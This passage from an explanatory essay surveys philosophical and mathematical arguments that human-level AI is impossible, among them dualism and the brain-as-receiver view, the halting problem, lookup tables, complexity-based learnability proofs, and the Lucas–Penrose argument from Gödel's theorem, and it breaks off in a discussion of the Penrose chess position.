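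Suppose that a synapse releases transmitter on 30% of impulses, and that a person's intention raises this to 40%. Researchers who could watch the synapse through 1,000 impulses would expect about 300 releases from physics alone, give or take 15, but would see about 400. The mind could keep the average at 30% by suppressing releases at other times, but to produce an action it would still have to make many synapses release transmitter together at the right moment. Releases would then coincide with each other and with the person's intentions more often than physics predicts.

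If the mind left no such pattern, its choices would be statistically the same as chance. A simulation that used random numbers with the correct odds would then perform as well as the person on average, so such a mind would not limit human-level AI. Summhammer reports that Chalmers and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen suggested conscious choices might not follow the usual quantum odds and might be more "intelligent" as a result. A mind that departed from those odds could matter for AI, and experiments could also detect it.

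### The brain as a receiver

The mind depends heavily on the brain, which is an obvious objection to the soul. William James replied in his 1898 lecture *Human Immortality* that the brain might transmit thought instead of producing it, much as a prism transmits light and shapes it on the way through. Today people usually compare the brain to a radio, because breaking a radio ruins the music it plays without affecting the orchestra performing elsewhere.

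The radio comparison shows that the mind's dependence on the brain doesn't disprove the soul, but it fits the details of brain damage less well. People who lose both hippocampi, structures deep in the temporal lobes, can often hold an intelligent conversation and forget it minutes later. Other injuries leave people unable to recognise faces, or able to name tools but not animals. Some dementias make considerate people callous. A faulty radio crackles or loses a station, but it doesn't remove one category of words from a programme or change a character's personality.

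A defender of the receiver view can say that the brain is an elaborate receiver that stores memories, recognises faces, looks up words and shapes temperament, but this means that a physical device does all of these jobs. Each job assigned to the receiver leaves less for the soul to contribute to performance, so a machine would lose less by lacking a soul.

General anaesthesia raises a similar difficulty. Drugs such as propofol, which works mainly by strengthening signals that inhibit neurons, make a patient unresponsive within about a minute, and most patients afterwards report no experiences from the time they were under. If the brain were only a receiver, one might expect the soul to go on thinking while cut off from the body and to remember it later. A defender of this view can reply that people form no memories while the receiver is off, but this again makes memory a function of the brain.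 None of this rules out the receiver view, though it leaves few predictions that distinguish it from materialism.

The receiver view is also a weak basis for a limit on AI. If a brain picks up thought because of its physical structure, people might be able to build a device with the relevant structure that picks it up too.

### Whether a program could reproduce the effects

Chalmers concedes that human-level AI may be impossible if a non-physical mind influences the brain and nobody can emulate or create the processes involved. He doubts that this obstacle exists, partly because evidence for such a mind is lacking. Even if consciousness helps to cause behaviour, he also sees little reason to think that no emulation could play the same role.

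A dualist also has to answer Chalmers's second argument for AI, which doesn't rely on copying brains. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who do have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The dualist can reply that evolution had non-mechanical help. That reply is consistent, but it adds another unsupported claim to the dualist's position.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, draw a far more pessimistic conclusion about AI from the idea that consciousness has effects. They are not dualists. They think consciousness is a physical feature of systems that maintain themselves as living bodies do, and they cite Popper and Eccles, among others, for the possibility that it has causal power. Their argument runs roughly like this:

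1. A computation is a description that an observer applies to a physical process, so it has no causal power of its own.
2. Consciousness is not a computation, and it may have causal power.
3. If it does, no system that only computes can reproduce everything that a conscious human agent causes.
4. So computation alone cannot achieve AGI, meaning the full replication of human intelligence in all areas of life.

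Even if line 1 is correct and calling one voltage a 1 and another a 0 is a matter of interpretation, the voltages still move a robot's arm or put words on a screen. Line 3 may be true in a sense that doesn't affect performance. For example, a conscious agent warms the chair it sits on, but human-level AI doesn't have to reproduce that. Bishop and Nasuto accept that the outputs of language models are, in many practical contexts, indistinguishable from those of competent people.

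Even if consciousness affects behaviour, it would limit AI only if some of those effects were ones that no program could reproduce or match. Computers accurately predict the tides that the Moon's gravity causes, without reproducing that gravity. Similarly, if pain makes people withdraw their hands from a stove, a program can work out when a hand should move, whether or not the program feels anything.

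Bishop and Nasuto's mathematical argument draws on the biologist Robert Rosen, who held that organisms differ from mechanisms because the whole organism produces and maintains its own parts. His student Aloisius Louie later gave a proof that a system either has this organisation completely or lacks it, so nobody could produce it by gradually adding components to a mechanism. Bishop and Nasuto compare this to drawing a curve with shorter and shorter straight lines, which can approximate the curve as closely as one likes but never become it. This comparison weakens their case against human-level AI, because a close enough approximation of human performance would meet the definition. A computer model already closely approximates the life cycle of JCVI-syn3A, a minimal bacterium that makes its own parts.

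They also say that engineers could in principle build a non-biological system with the right physical organisation, and that it could be conscious. So even if their argument succeeded, it would limit only what computation can achieve, and other artificial systems might still reach the human level.

An interactionist might argue that the soul's choices are free and therefore follow no rule. That could make it impossible to predict exactly what a person will do, but performing as well as a person is a different task. When a problem has a right answer, good reasoners tend to agree on it, and being free to give another answer doesn't help. When many answers are good, as with a melody, a machine can succeed with a different answer from the one a composer would have freely chosen. Freedom alone doesn't make a choice better, so the interactionist would still have to show that free choices are better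 than anything a machine could find.

### Whether a machine could have a soul

In his 1950 paper on the imitation game, Turing replied to the "theological objection" that animals and machines cannot think because thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given only to people. Turing did not accept this but answered in theological terms. He argued that saying a machine cannot have a soul restricts God's power. God could surely give a soul to an elephant, though he would presumably do so only if the elephant also had a brain good enough to serve it, and the same applies to machines. People who built such machines would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates", and would no more usurp God's power than parents do when they have children.

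Turing called this speculation and was not much impressed by theological arguments on either side. *God, souls, and Turing* argues that the objection is stronger than he supposed. His reply shows at most that God could give machines souls, and a believer may have religious reasons to think that God won't. But the objection is about whether a machine can think, so it limits what a machine can do only if some task requires thinking in this sense. Turing suspected that people who held the objection would not be interested in any test of performance.

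Cutter defines AGI purely by its behaviour and the way its parts function, and argues that if people have souls and engineers eventually build an AGI, we should give a probability of more than about 0.25 to some future AI systems having souls. The first argument is that if intelligent aliens made of green goo landed on Earth, few dualists would dismiss the idea that they had souls, and it is hard to find a relevant difference between the aliens and an AI that resembled people to the same degree. The second argument is about why living human bodies have souls and rocks don't. A plausible answer is that a body can give a soul detailed information about its surroundings, store memories for it, and express its decisions in complex behaviour. A machine that worked enough like a human body could do these things too.

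Cutter assumes that AGI exists, so these arguments can't show that it is possible. They do cast doubt on the claim that nothing artificial could produce a soul's effects. If anything fit to have a soul receives one, engineers who needed a soul would only have to build a machine fit to have one. One difficulty is that a machine that needed a soul to behave intelligently would not yet be doing so when it was supposed to receive one. But the same is true of human embryos, which many dualists think receive their souls long before they can behave intelligently.

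A soul with free will might also be unable to act through a digital computer, because engineers design these machines so that microscopic chance events don't affect what they do. Cutter replies that a soul could be rational without that kind of freedom, and that chance events may have more effect on future machines.

Cutter also proposes an experiment. Start two computers in the same physical state, run the same AI program on both with the same inputs, and see whether the outputs ever differ. Suppose that someone begins with a probability of 0.5 that the machines have souls, and thinks that souls would make the outputs differ half the time and that nothing else could. Any difference would then prove that there were souls, and identical outputs would lower the probability to

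(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

In practice, differences would prove much less, because language models often give different answers to the same question. Their software usually picks words partly at random, and small changes in the order of arithmetic can alter a result. Experimenters would have to rule out every such cause before a difference could count as evidence of a soul.

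## What non-computability would and would not rule out

Dualists believe that part of the mind is non-physical. Other sceptics care less about whether the mind is physical than about whether a program could do what it does. They have a promising starting point, because there are mathematical problems that no program can solve, however powerful the computer. If people could solve one of these problems, no program could fully match them.

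### The halting problem

Some programs finish and stop, while others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. The halting problem is to write a single program that takes the text of any program, together with an input for it, and always works out correctly whether it will stop. The proof that nobody can do this goes back to Turing's work in 1936:

1. Suppose that such a program exists, and call it H.
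2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of any program, D runs H to find out whether that program would halt if its input were its own text. If H's output is "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H's output is "runs forever", D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If H's output is "halts", D runs forever. If H's output is "runs forever", D halts.
4. H is wrong about D either way, so no program can do what H was supposed to do.

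The proof that the halting problem is undecidable rules out only a method that works for every program. Engineers have built verification tools that can determine whether many programs halt, and *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tests language models on the same task, using problems from a software verification competition. In that test, a model that predicts that a program can run forever must also supply evidence that a machine can check.

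People have no general method for telling whether a program will halt either. A program could search for positive whole numbers with *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*, where *n* is greater than 2, and halt if it finds any. Mathematicians took more than 350 years, until Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s, to establish that this program never halts, which anyone who could see whether programs halt would have known at once.

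*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) uses a similar proof to show a limit on AI. Suppose an AI system never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know", and people can assume it is accurate. Someone could replace H with this system and build D around it, so that D stops only if the system answers "runs forever". Both definite answers would then be wrong, so the system has to answer "don't know", and D runs forever. A person who trusts the system can follow this reasoning to the answer that the system could not give. The paper proves a version of this for planning problems. But the theorem covers only systems that never make mistakes, a standard that people do not meet.

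### The Church–Turing theses

In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church each proposed a precise definition of computation, and the two definitions cover exactly the same functions. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these are all the functions anyone can work out by following a definite step-by-step procedure, with unlimited time and paper. Nobody can prove this, because "definite procedure" is an informal idea, but the other serious attempts to make it precise have led to the same functions. Someone can accept the thesis and still think that mathematicians have insights that follow no procedure.

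The physical Church–Turing thesis is the much stronger conjecture that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy, whether or not anyone is following a procedure. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a similar principle in 1985, but his version required perfect simulation by a universal quantum computer. An ordinary Turing machine can compute everything that a quantum computer can, though perhaps far more slowly, so quantum computers do not contradict the conjecture.

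Whether the physical thesis is true depends on what nature is like. There could logically be a crystal that glows green when shown the text of a program that will halt, and red when shown one that will run forever. If physicists found one, the physical thesis would be false, but the original thesis would survive, because a person consulting the crystal is not following a procedure that works by itself. Aaronson, in *Can computers become conscious?*, keeps the physical thesis because he sees no compelling reason to believe in anything like the crystal. He adds that there is little evidence that brains can quickly solve even the hard problems that computers can solve slowly. Penrose disagrees, and his theory of the brain requires new physics that no program can simulate. Even if such physics exists, brains might not use it.

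### Minds as oracle machines

In 1939, Turing imagined a system that could exceed computation, an ordinary computing machine with access to an "oracle" that answers questions of some non-computable kind in a single step. He didn't explain how the oracle worked, except to say that it could not be a machine. An oracle for the halting problem would determine whether any given program stops.

This is a useful model of what many sceptics believe, with the brain doing the ordinary processing and a soul or an exotic physical process acting as the oracle. A person with a halting oracle could have settled Fermat's problem by writing a program to search for a counterexample and asking the oracle whether it would ever halt. The same method would settle any other conjecture that a single counterexample would refute, but no mathematician works this way.

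A sceptic could propose a weaker oracle, which answers only some questions or only in moments of inspiration. That fits the history of mathematics better. But the weaker and less reliable the oracle is, the harder it is to distinguish a person who has one from a person who uses good but fallible methods, which a program can also use.

An oracle would not remove every limit. If H and D can both consult it, the proof above also shows that no machine with this oracle can determine which machines of the same kind will halt. Aaronson also doubts that an oracle would explain consciousness, since a device that solves the halting problem seems just as robotic as one that doesn't. He compares the oracle to a hardware upgrade.

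### Every finite task has a program

Any function with finitely many possible inputs is computable, because a program can consist of a table that lists the right output for each input. This limits every objection based on non-computability. The halting problem is non-computable only because it covers infinitely many combinations of program and input. If the program and its input are each limited to 1,000 characters, a table of all the right answers exists, although nobody knows how to fill it in.

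"Computable" therefore means less than it seems to. Whether there is life on Jupiter's moon Europa is computable in the mathematical sense, because one program prints "yes", another prints "no", and one of them is right. That doesn't tell us which one.

People live for a limited time, and their senses can distinguish only a limited number of signals, so a person could have only finitely many histories of experience. A finite table could list what the person would do after each history or, if chance is involved, the probability of each possible action, to any desired accuracy. The table would cover memory and learning, because each entry would depend on everything that had happened to the person so far.

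No finite record of what people do can prove that they compute something machines cannot. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make the related point that any finite set of observations is consistent with infinitely many functions. Ten thousand correct answers about whether programs halt would fit the non-computable halting function, but also a lookup table with ten thousand entries, which is computable.

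Such a record could still be evidence of an unusual ability. Suppose a woman answered questions about ten thousand programs that no known method could settle, and other people confirmed her answers years later. A table could reproduce her answers, but nobody could have written it before she gave them. Observers would have good reason to suspect that she had an unusual ability, though they couldn't exclude an ordinary method that nobody had discovered. Nobody has produced a record like this.

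### Block's conversation machine

In a 1981 thought experiment, Ned Block described a machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up its replies in a table. Programmers first list every sensible conversation that fits into a limited time, such as an hour. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line from it. Block argued that sensible behaviour is not enough for intelligence, since the machine's replies are always sensible but the only intelligence involved seems to be that of the programmers.

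The machine is also far too large to build. Suppose that it only has to reply to single texts of 1,000 characters, about the length of a long paragraph, in an alphabet of 30 symbols. The number of possible texts is

30¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10^(1000 × log₁₀ 30) ≈ 10¹⁴⁷⁷.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom could store one entry, there would be room for every text of 54 characters, but not for every text of 55.

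Most of these texts are gibberish, but leaving them out helps little. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit of information per letter, which would still leave about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, plausible texts of this length. The table's existence as a mathematical object proves that the task is computable, but nobody will ever make one.

### Whether a short, fast program exists

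A lookup table is often a very inefficient way to do a task that has a good method. A table of sums for every pair of 100-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰⁰ entries, while the method children learn at school fits into a few lines of code and takes about a hundred steps. Both are programs, and computability theory treats them alike. Complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory a problem needs grow with its size, explains the difference.

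Complexity theorists usually count a method as efficient, or tractable, if the number of steps it takes grows like a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*², and as inefficient if that number grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. When *n* is 100, *n*² is 10,000 steps and 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰.

Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) applies this distinction to the conversation table, whose size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. To derive a limit on AI from the table's size, one would have to show that every program that passes Turing's test is similarly inefficient. According to *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021), nobody can prove this with current mathematics.

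There is also good evidence against it. Language models that store about a trillion (10¹²) numbers give sensible replies to texts much longer than 1,000 characters. They have faults, but they are far smaller than a table of every possible text. So is the brain, with its hundreds of trillions of connections. If a computer can simulate the brain's physics with a reasonable amount of computation, then a program of manageable size can do everything a person does. A sceptic who believes in a non-computable ingredient will reject that premise, but the case against AI then depends on evidence for the ingredient, not on the size of the table.

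### Whether machines can learn to be human-like

An efficient program might exist and still be impossible to find. For example, as *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) explains, Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a neural network with two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples perfectly. A fast general method for any NP-complete problem would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems that seem to have none. Yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of connections. The theorem concerns the worst possible sets of examples, and a trained network doesn't have to fit its examples perfectly.

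Van Rooij and her colleagues claim to have proved something much stronger, that nobody can feasibly create human-like or human-level AI by training it on data. Their argument doesn't rely on anything non-computable. They grant that human thought is a form of computation and that a program with human-like behaviour exists, but argue that nobody could find it in a realistic amount of time.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. The examples contain no errors or bias, and she may use any learning method, including those not yet invented. She has to find a program, below some maximum size, that behaves in a human-like way more often than chance, by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations become more complex. She doesn't have to succeed every time. They give her these advantages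 so that the real task can only be harder.

Their proof uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver sees examples of inputs and outputs and knows that one of two things is true. Either a small, efficient program predicts every output correctly, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which. The argument goes:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has an efficient method of learning human-like behaviour.
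2. Then she could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. She would run it on examples from the puzzle and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did better than chance, a perfect program must exist.
3. No efficient method solves Perfect-vs-Chance, as the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022, given standard assumptions in complexity theory.
4. So Dr. Ingenia has no efficient method of learning human-like behaviour.

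"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like in lenient tests but is wrong in exponentially many situations.

The error is in line 2. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that a learning method could work on examples of human behaviour and fail on examples from the puzzle. The puzzle allows almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including ones that resemble secret codes. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes people look at consist of objects and their parts. The proof therefore shows that every efficient learning method fails on some pattern, but not that human behaviour is such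 a pattern.

Guerzhoy illustrates this by applying the proof to image labelling. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, the mathematics stays the same and the proof concludes that no machine can feasibly learn to label them. Yet neural networks learned to do this more than a decade ago. The same proof would also show that machines can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

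A defender of the proof could say that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so human behaviour contains patterns that nobody can learn from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory and do such calculations on paper, and that learning becomes easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out the secret key used to encrypt a message, no machine will learn to predict the result. But no human observer could predict it either, so this is hardly a failure to reach human level.

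Guerzhoy seems right that the proof doesn't show human-like behaviour to be unlearnable, but doesn't claim to have shown that it is learnable. Language models also cast doubt on whether the theorem applies to people, because they predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, and Dr. Ingenia only had to beat chance. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may work for trivially simple situations, but they don't show that ordinary human writing is simple in this sense. Their target, human-like behaviour, is also stricter in one way than human-level AI, because a system can perform a task as well as people without behaving like them. A chess engine, for example, can win with moves no person would consider.

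Van Rooij still holds that no amount of training will bring AI systems to human-level cognition. She repeats the claim in *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a 2026 Radboud University article about a later paper she wrote with Olivia Guest.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. If physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language, then either producing such creatures is tractable or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This is evidence against the claim that no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language. It is weaker evidence against van Rooij and colleagues' argument, because evolution didn't work by learning from examples of human behaviour.

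### Marks on what no algorithm can do

Robert Marks, a computer science professor, uses non-computability to reach a broader conclusion in his book *Non-Computable You* (2022). As Richard Stevens summarises it in Mind Matters' *Brain Surgeon Shows Why AI Can Never Become Human*, the argument is roughly this:

1. AI can only carry out algorithms, so it cannot perform non-computable functions.
2. Many features of the human mind are non-computable, including compassion, grief, hope and faith.
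3. So AI lacks these features and can never become human-like.

Line 2 is unclear because, in mathematics, only functions and problems with definite inputs and outputs are computable or non-computable. The feeling of grief is not a function. If Marks means that running a program would not produce the feeling, he may be right, but the halting problem does not support that claim. A machine without the feeling might also still do every task as well as people.

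Suppose instead that line 2 is about what compassionate people do, such as replying well to a letter from someone whose father has died. If the letters and replies have a maximum length, a finite table could list an excellent reply to every possible letter, so the task is computable. If they can be any length, the task might be non-computable, but people could not do it either, because some letters would take longer than a lifetime to read.

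Marks could instead claim that no program of a practical size writes such letters as well as people do. If true, that would limit AI. Researchers could test the claim by asking bereaved people to compare letters without telling them who or what wrote each one.

Stevens adds that an algorithm's instructions always come from human minds. This doesn't limit what the algorithm can achieve, since the people who wrote the best chess programs lose to them.

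To show that AI is impossible because some human ability is non-computable, someone would have to specify the ability as a function on infinitely many inputs, prove that no program computes it, and give good reason to believe that people can evaluate it. Rapaport argues in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that any part of cognition is non-computable, and that no such argument is generally accepted, as the halting proof is. The best-known attempt starts from Gödel's theorem.

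## The argument from Gödel's theorem and how its predictions have fared

J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose both used a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 to argue that people can do something in mathematics that programs cannot. For any given machine, they argued, the theorem gives a statement of arithmetic that the machine can never prove but that a person can see is true.

### Gödel's theorems

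A formal system has a language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving further statements, all precise enough that a program can check any proof. Peano arithmetic, the standard example, has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and a rule for reasoning by induction. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true.

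Gödel's two incompleteness theorems apply to every formal system F that is consistent and includes enough basic arithmetic:

- There is a statement of arithmetic that F can neither prove nor disprove.
- F cannot prove that F is consistent.

The statement Gödel constructed for the first theorem is the Gödel sentence of F, or G(F). It takes four steps to build:

1. Give every formula and every proof in F its own number, for example by replacing each character with a two-digit code and running the codes together. Checking whether one number encodes a proof of the formula with another number is then a calculation, so the language of arithmetic can express the claim that F has no proof of formula *n*.
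2. Some formulas contain a blank, *x*. If *n* is the number of such a formula, let diag(*n*) be the number of the sentence that results from filling the blank with *n* itself.
3. Write the formula "F has no proof of the sentence numbered diag(*x*)", and call its number *d*.
4. Fill the blank with *d*. The result is G(F). It is true exactly when F has no proof of the sentence numbered diag(*d*), and that sentence is G(F).

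The philosopher W. V. Quine found a way to do something similar in English: "has no proof when it follows its own quotation" has no proof when it follows its own quotation. The sentence describes how to build a sentence, and anyone who follows the instructions gets the original sentence.

Suppose F proved G(F). The proof would have a number, and F could confirm by calculation that this number encoded a proof of G(F). F would then have proved the negation of G(F) as well, and would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G(F), which makes G(F) true. (Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency to show that F cannot disprove G(F) either. J. Barkley Rosser found a way around this in 1936.)

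F can reproduce this reasoning, so it can prove the statement "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove that it was consistent, it could prove G(F), which no consistent F can do. A consistent F therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is the second theorem.

### Lucas and Penrose

Lucas's 1961 argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a machine has all the arithmetical powers of Lucas's mind. The statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
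2. F is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, so F cannot prove G(F).
3. Lucas can see that G(F) is true.
4. So Lucas can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine does not match his mind.
5. The same is true of every machine, so the mind is not a machine.

If an engineer gave the machine G(F) as an extra axiom, the enlarged system would have a new Gödel sentence, and Lucas could point to that one. He thought of the argument as a contest in which the mind could always answer the latest change to the machine.

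Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) is more careful about what people would have to know:

1. Suppose that F captures all the methods by which mathematicians establish truths beyond doubt.
2. Mathematicians could come to know that F is sound, either by learning that F is the system they use or by examining its axioms and rules.
3. They would then know that G(F) is true.
4. F cannot prove G(F), so F does not capture their methods after all.

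Penrose concluded from Gödel's theorem that mathematical understanding depends on something no computer can simulate, and he looked for it in the physics of the brain. Most logicians and philosophers who have examined the argument think it fails, though they disagree about where.

### Knowing that a system is consistent

Putnam objected to line 3 of Lucas's argument before Lucas published it. Gödel's reasoning shows that G(F) is true *if* F is consistent. Lucas can assert G(F) on its own only if he knows that F is consistent. The machine can prove the "if" statement too, so Lucas has no advantage unless he has some way of recognising consistency that the machine lacks.

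Logicians have a poor record of recognising consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years on a system whose axioms looked obviously true to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Quine published a system in 1940 that Rosser showed to be inconsistent two years later. Nobody knew whether another of Quine's systems, New Foundations, was consistent from 1937 until Randall Holmes found a proof, which Sky Wilshaw finished checking by computer in 2024. Before Holmes's proof, nobody knew whether the Gödel sentence of New Foundations was true.

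People have good reason to think Peano arithmetic is consistent, because its axioms plainly describe the whole numbers. But standard set theory can prove this, so a machine that uses set theory can reach the same conclusion. It would be much harder to judge whether a system that matched everything a mathematician's brain can do was consistent.

Lucas's claim to have the last word has the same problem. A program can also add a Gödel sentence to a system, then add the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, and so on. As Turing showed in the 1930s, it can continue past infinitely many additions as long as it has a notation for how far it has gone. These notations become increasingly hard to recognise as valid, and no program can recognise all the valid ones, but nobody has shown that people can either.

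### A mind that cannot identify itself

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that Lucas might be a machine without knowing which one. On this view, Gödel's theorem shows at most that a person who is a consistent machine can't work out by their own reasoning which machine they are.

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) uses a similar idea against Penrose's line 2. If a sound formal system F captured human reasoning, the theorem would lead us to expect that people could not tell F was sound. That isn't surprising, because F might be as complicated as the brain, and there is no reason people should be able to judge the soundness of every system they are shown.

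A brain scan that identified F would bring in information from outside F. A machine could also learn from a scan which system it was and conclude, without contradiction, that its Gödel sentence was true. A contradiction arises only if this knowledge can be derived within F, and nobody can find out by introspection which program they run.

The remaining option is to inspect F's axioms and rules. Penrose argued that mathematicians must be able to see that each rule is valid, since they would hardly rely on rules they found dubious. Chalmers replied that a brain simulation would take in a statement, do an enormous amount of processing, and output "yes" or "no", which is nothing like a list of axioms and rules. A theorem by the logician William Craig lets one construct a matching set of axioms and rules for any such program. But a "rule" constructed this way might be as complicated as the original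 program, and inspecting it would be no easier than inspecting a whole brain.

Today's language models illustrate the point better than anything available in 1995. Nobody can read through the numbers stored in a large model and tell which statements of arithmetic it will accept, and neither can the model itself.

### Minds that make mistakes

Another reply, held by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, is that human reasoning may be inconsistent. People certainly contradict themselves. If human reasoning is inconsistent, line 2 of Lucas's argument is false of any machine that matches human reasoning, because Gödel's theorem puts no limit on what an inconsistent system can prove.

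Lucas and Penrose answered that people correct their mistakes when someone points them out. Penrose's argument concerns only conclusions that mathematicians regard as unassailable after checking. Chalmers has some sympathy with this and doesn't want the defence of AI to depend on human error. If error were the only flaw in the argument, a sound machine could never reproduce part of people's arithmetical ability, and people would somehow have to be unsound to see that Gödel sentences are true, which he finds very implausible.

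Allowing for mistakes matters more for machines than for people. The theorems limit only systems that never contradict themselves, and every present-day AI system can contradict itself. Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent. The Indian Express' *Gödel and the logical limits of AI* suggests that the theorems may limit language models anyway, because the models are based on probability and statistics, which are formal systems. But a model's answers aren't theorems of probability theory, just as a weather forecast isn't a theorem of the arithmetic used to produce it. Like a mathematician, a model can guess, make mistakes and check its work.

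### Penrose's argument from self-knowledge

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that most commentators missed. It doesn't require anyone to inspect a system and see that it is sound. In Chalmers's simplified version, with a mathematician added for clarity, it runs:

1. Suppose a mathematician knows that F captures her reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so she knows that F is sound. Let F′ be F together with the statement "F captures my reasoning". She knows that F′ is sound too, because adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound.
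3. So she knows that G(F′) is true.
4. F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But she reasons as F does and knows that she does, so she can establish only what F′ can prove. This contradicts line 3.
6. So she cannot know that F captures her reasoning.

Even if it succeeded, the argument would show only that the mathematician could never know which formal system captures her reasoning, not that no such system exists. That would still be a striking result, because neuroscientists could never discover that a person's mind was a particular program and convince that person of it. Chalmers found no obvious error in the argument, but after discussions with Daryl McCullough he came to think that the problem is in line 2, where the mathematician is certain that her own reasoning is sound.

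His evidence is that this certainty causes a contradiction even when nobody mentions a formal system. Take any reasoner who can do basic arithmetic, knows what it believes, and knows that it draws simple logical conclusions from its beliefs. Write B(*A*) for "the reasoner believes *A*". The construction Gödel used gives a sentence *G* for which the reasoner can prove

*G* ↔ not B(*G*),

so *G* is true exactly when the reasoner doesn't believe it. Now suppose that the reasoner is also certain that it never believes a contradiction. It can argue as follows:

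- If I believed *G*, I would believe that I did not believe *G*, because that follows from *G*.
- I would also know that I believed *G*, so I would believe a contradiction.
- I never believe a contradiction, so I do not believe *G*.
- But then *G* is true, and I have just proved it, so I believe it after all.

The contradiction arises whether or not the reasoner is a program, so an immaterial soul would face it too. One could reject another assumption instead, such as that the reasoner knows its own beliefs, but Penrose also relies on these other assumptions. Chalmers seems right that people, even if they are sound, can't be certain of it in the way the argument requires.

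### What Turing and Gödel concluded

Turing discussed this kind of argument in his 1950 paper under the name "the mathematical objection". He accepted that any particular machine will answer some questions wrongly or not at all, but he said that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limitation. He added that someone who catches out a machine in this way has beaten only that machine, since another might answer the question easily, and that nobody can beat all machines at once.

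People have the same kind of limit. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but this doesn't make them better at reasoning than Lucas.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* proves a theorem with a similar structure about AI systems that never give a wrong answer. People can prove something that such a system cannot, but only because they assume that the system is accurate. A different machine that made the same assumption could follow the same short proof. Unlike the argument by Lucas and Penrose, the paper does not claim to show a difference between human reasoning and AI in general.

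In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human mind could ever solve. He allowed that both might be true. He believed that human reason can settle every question it can raise, which favours the first option, but he did not think his theorem proved that option. Since mathematicians have left many problems unsolved, the second option is at least as easy to believe, and it is compatible with human-level AI.

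### From logic to performance

Lucas and Penrose make the logical claim that no formal system captures everything people could in principle come to know about arithmetic. A forecast of AI depends on the practical claim that mathematical insight gives people a lasting advantage over machines at some task. The logical claim could be true and the practical one false if, for example, people surpass any given machine only on huge artificial sentences that nobody would want to prove.

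Mathematicians don't seem to need anything beyond a formal system for ordinary mathematics. The logician Solomon Feferman argued against Penrose that everyday mathematics can be formalized, and almost all of it fits within standard set theory. Given unlimited time, a simple program that lists every possible proof in that system, shortest first, would reach every theorem mathematicians have proved there. So in ordinary mathematics, people's advantage over such a program has always been that they find proofs sooner. Gödel's theorems have no bearing on that speed, because they concern which statements have proofs.

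Penrose did expect human understanding to show up in performance, however, and he proposed a test.

### The Penrose chess position

In 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published a chess position that most players could supposedly solve at a glance and computers could not. White has a king and four pawns against Black's king, queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. The institute asked how White could draw or even win. Doggers reported in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* that after five minutes of analysis, the engine Stockfish 8 scored the position at −28, which means a lead for Black worth 28 pawns, or about three queens.

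Black's advantage is useless because the pawns have locked the queen, rooks and king into one side of the board, where none of them has a legal move. The bishops can move, but all three are on dark squares, and a bishop never leaves the colour it starts on. White can move the king diagonally to keep it on light squares, where the bishops can never attack it. White must only avoid capturing a rook with a pawn, which would let Black's pieces out. If both sides play fifty moves with no capture or pawn move, the game is a draw.

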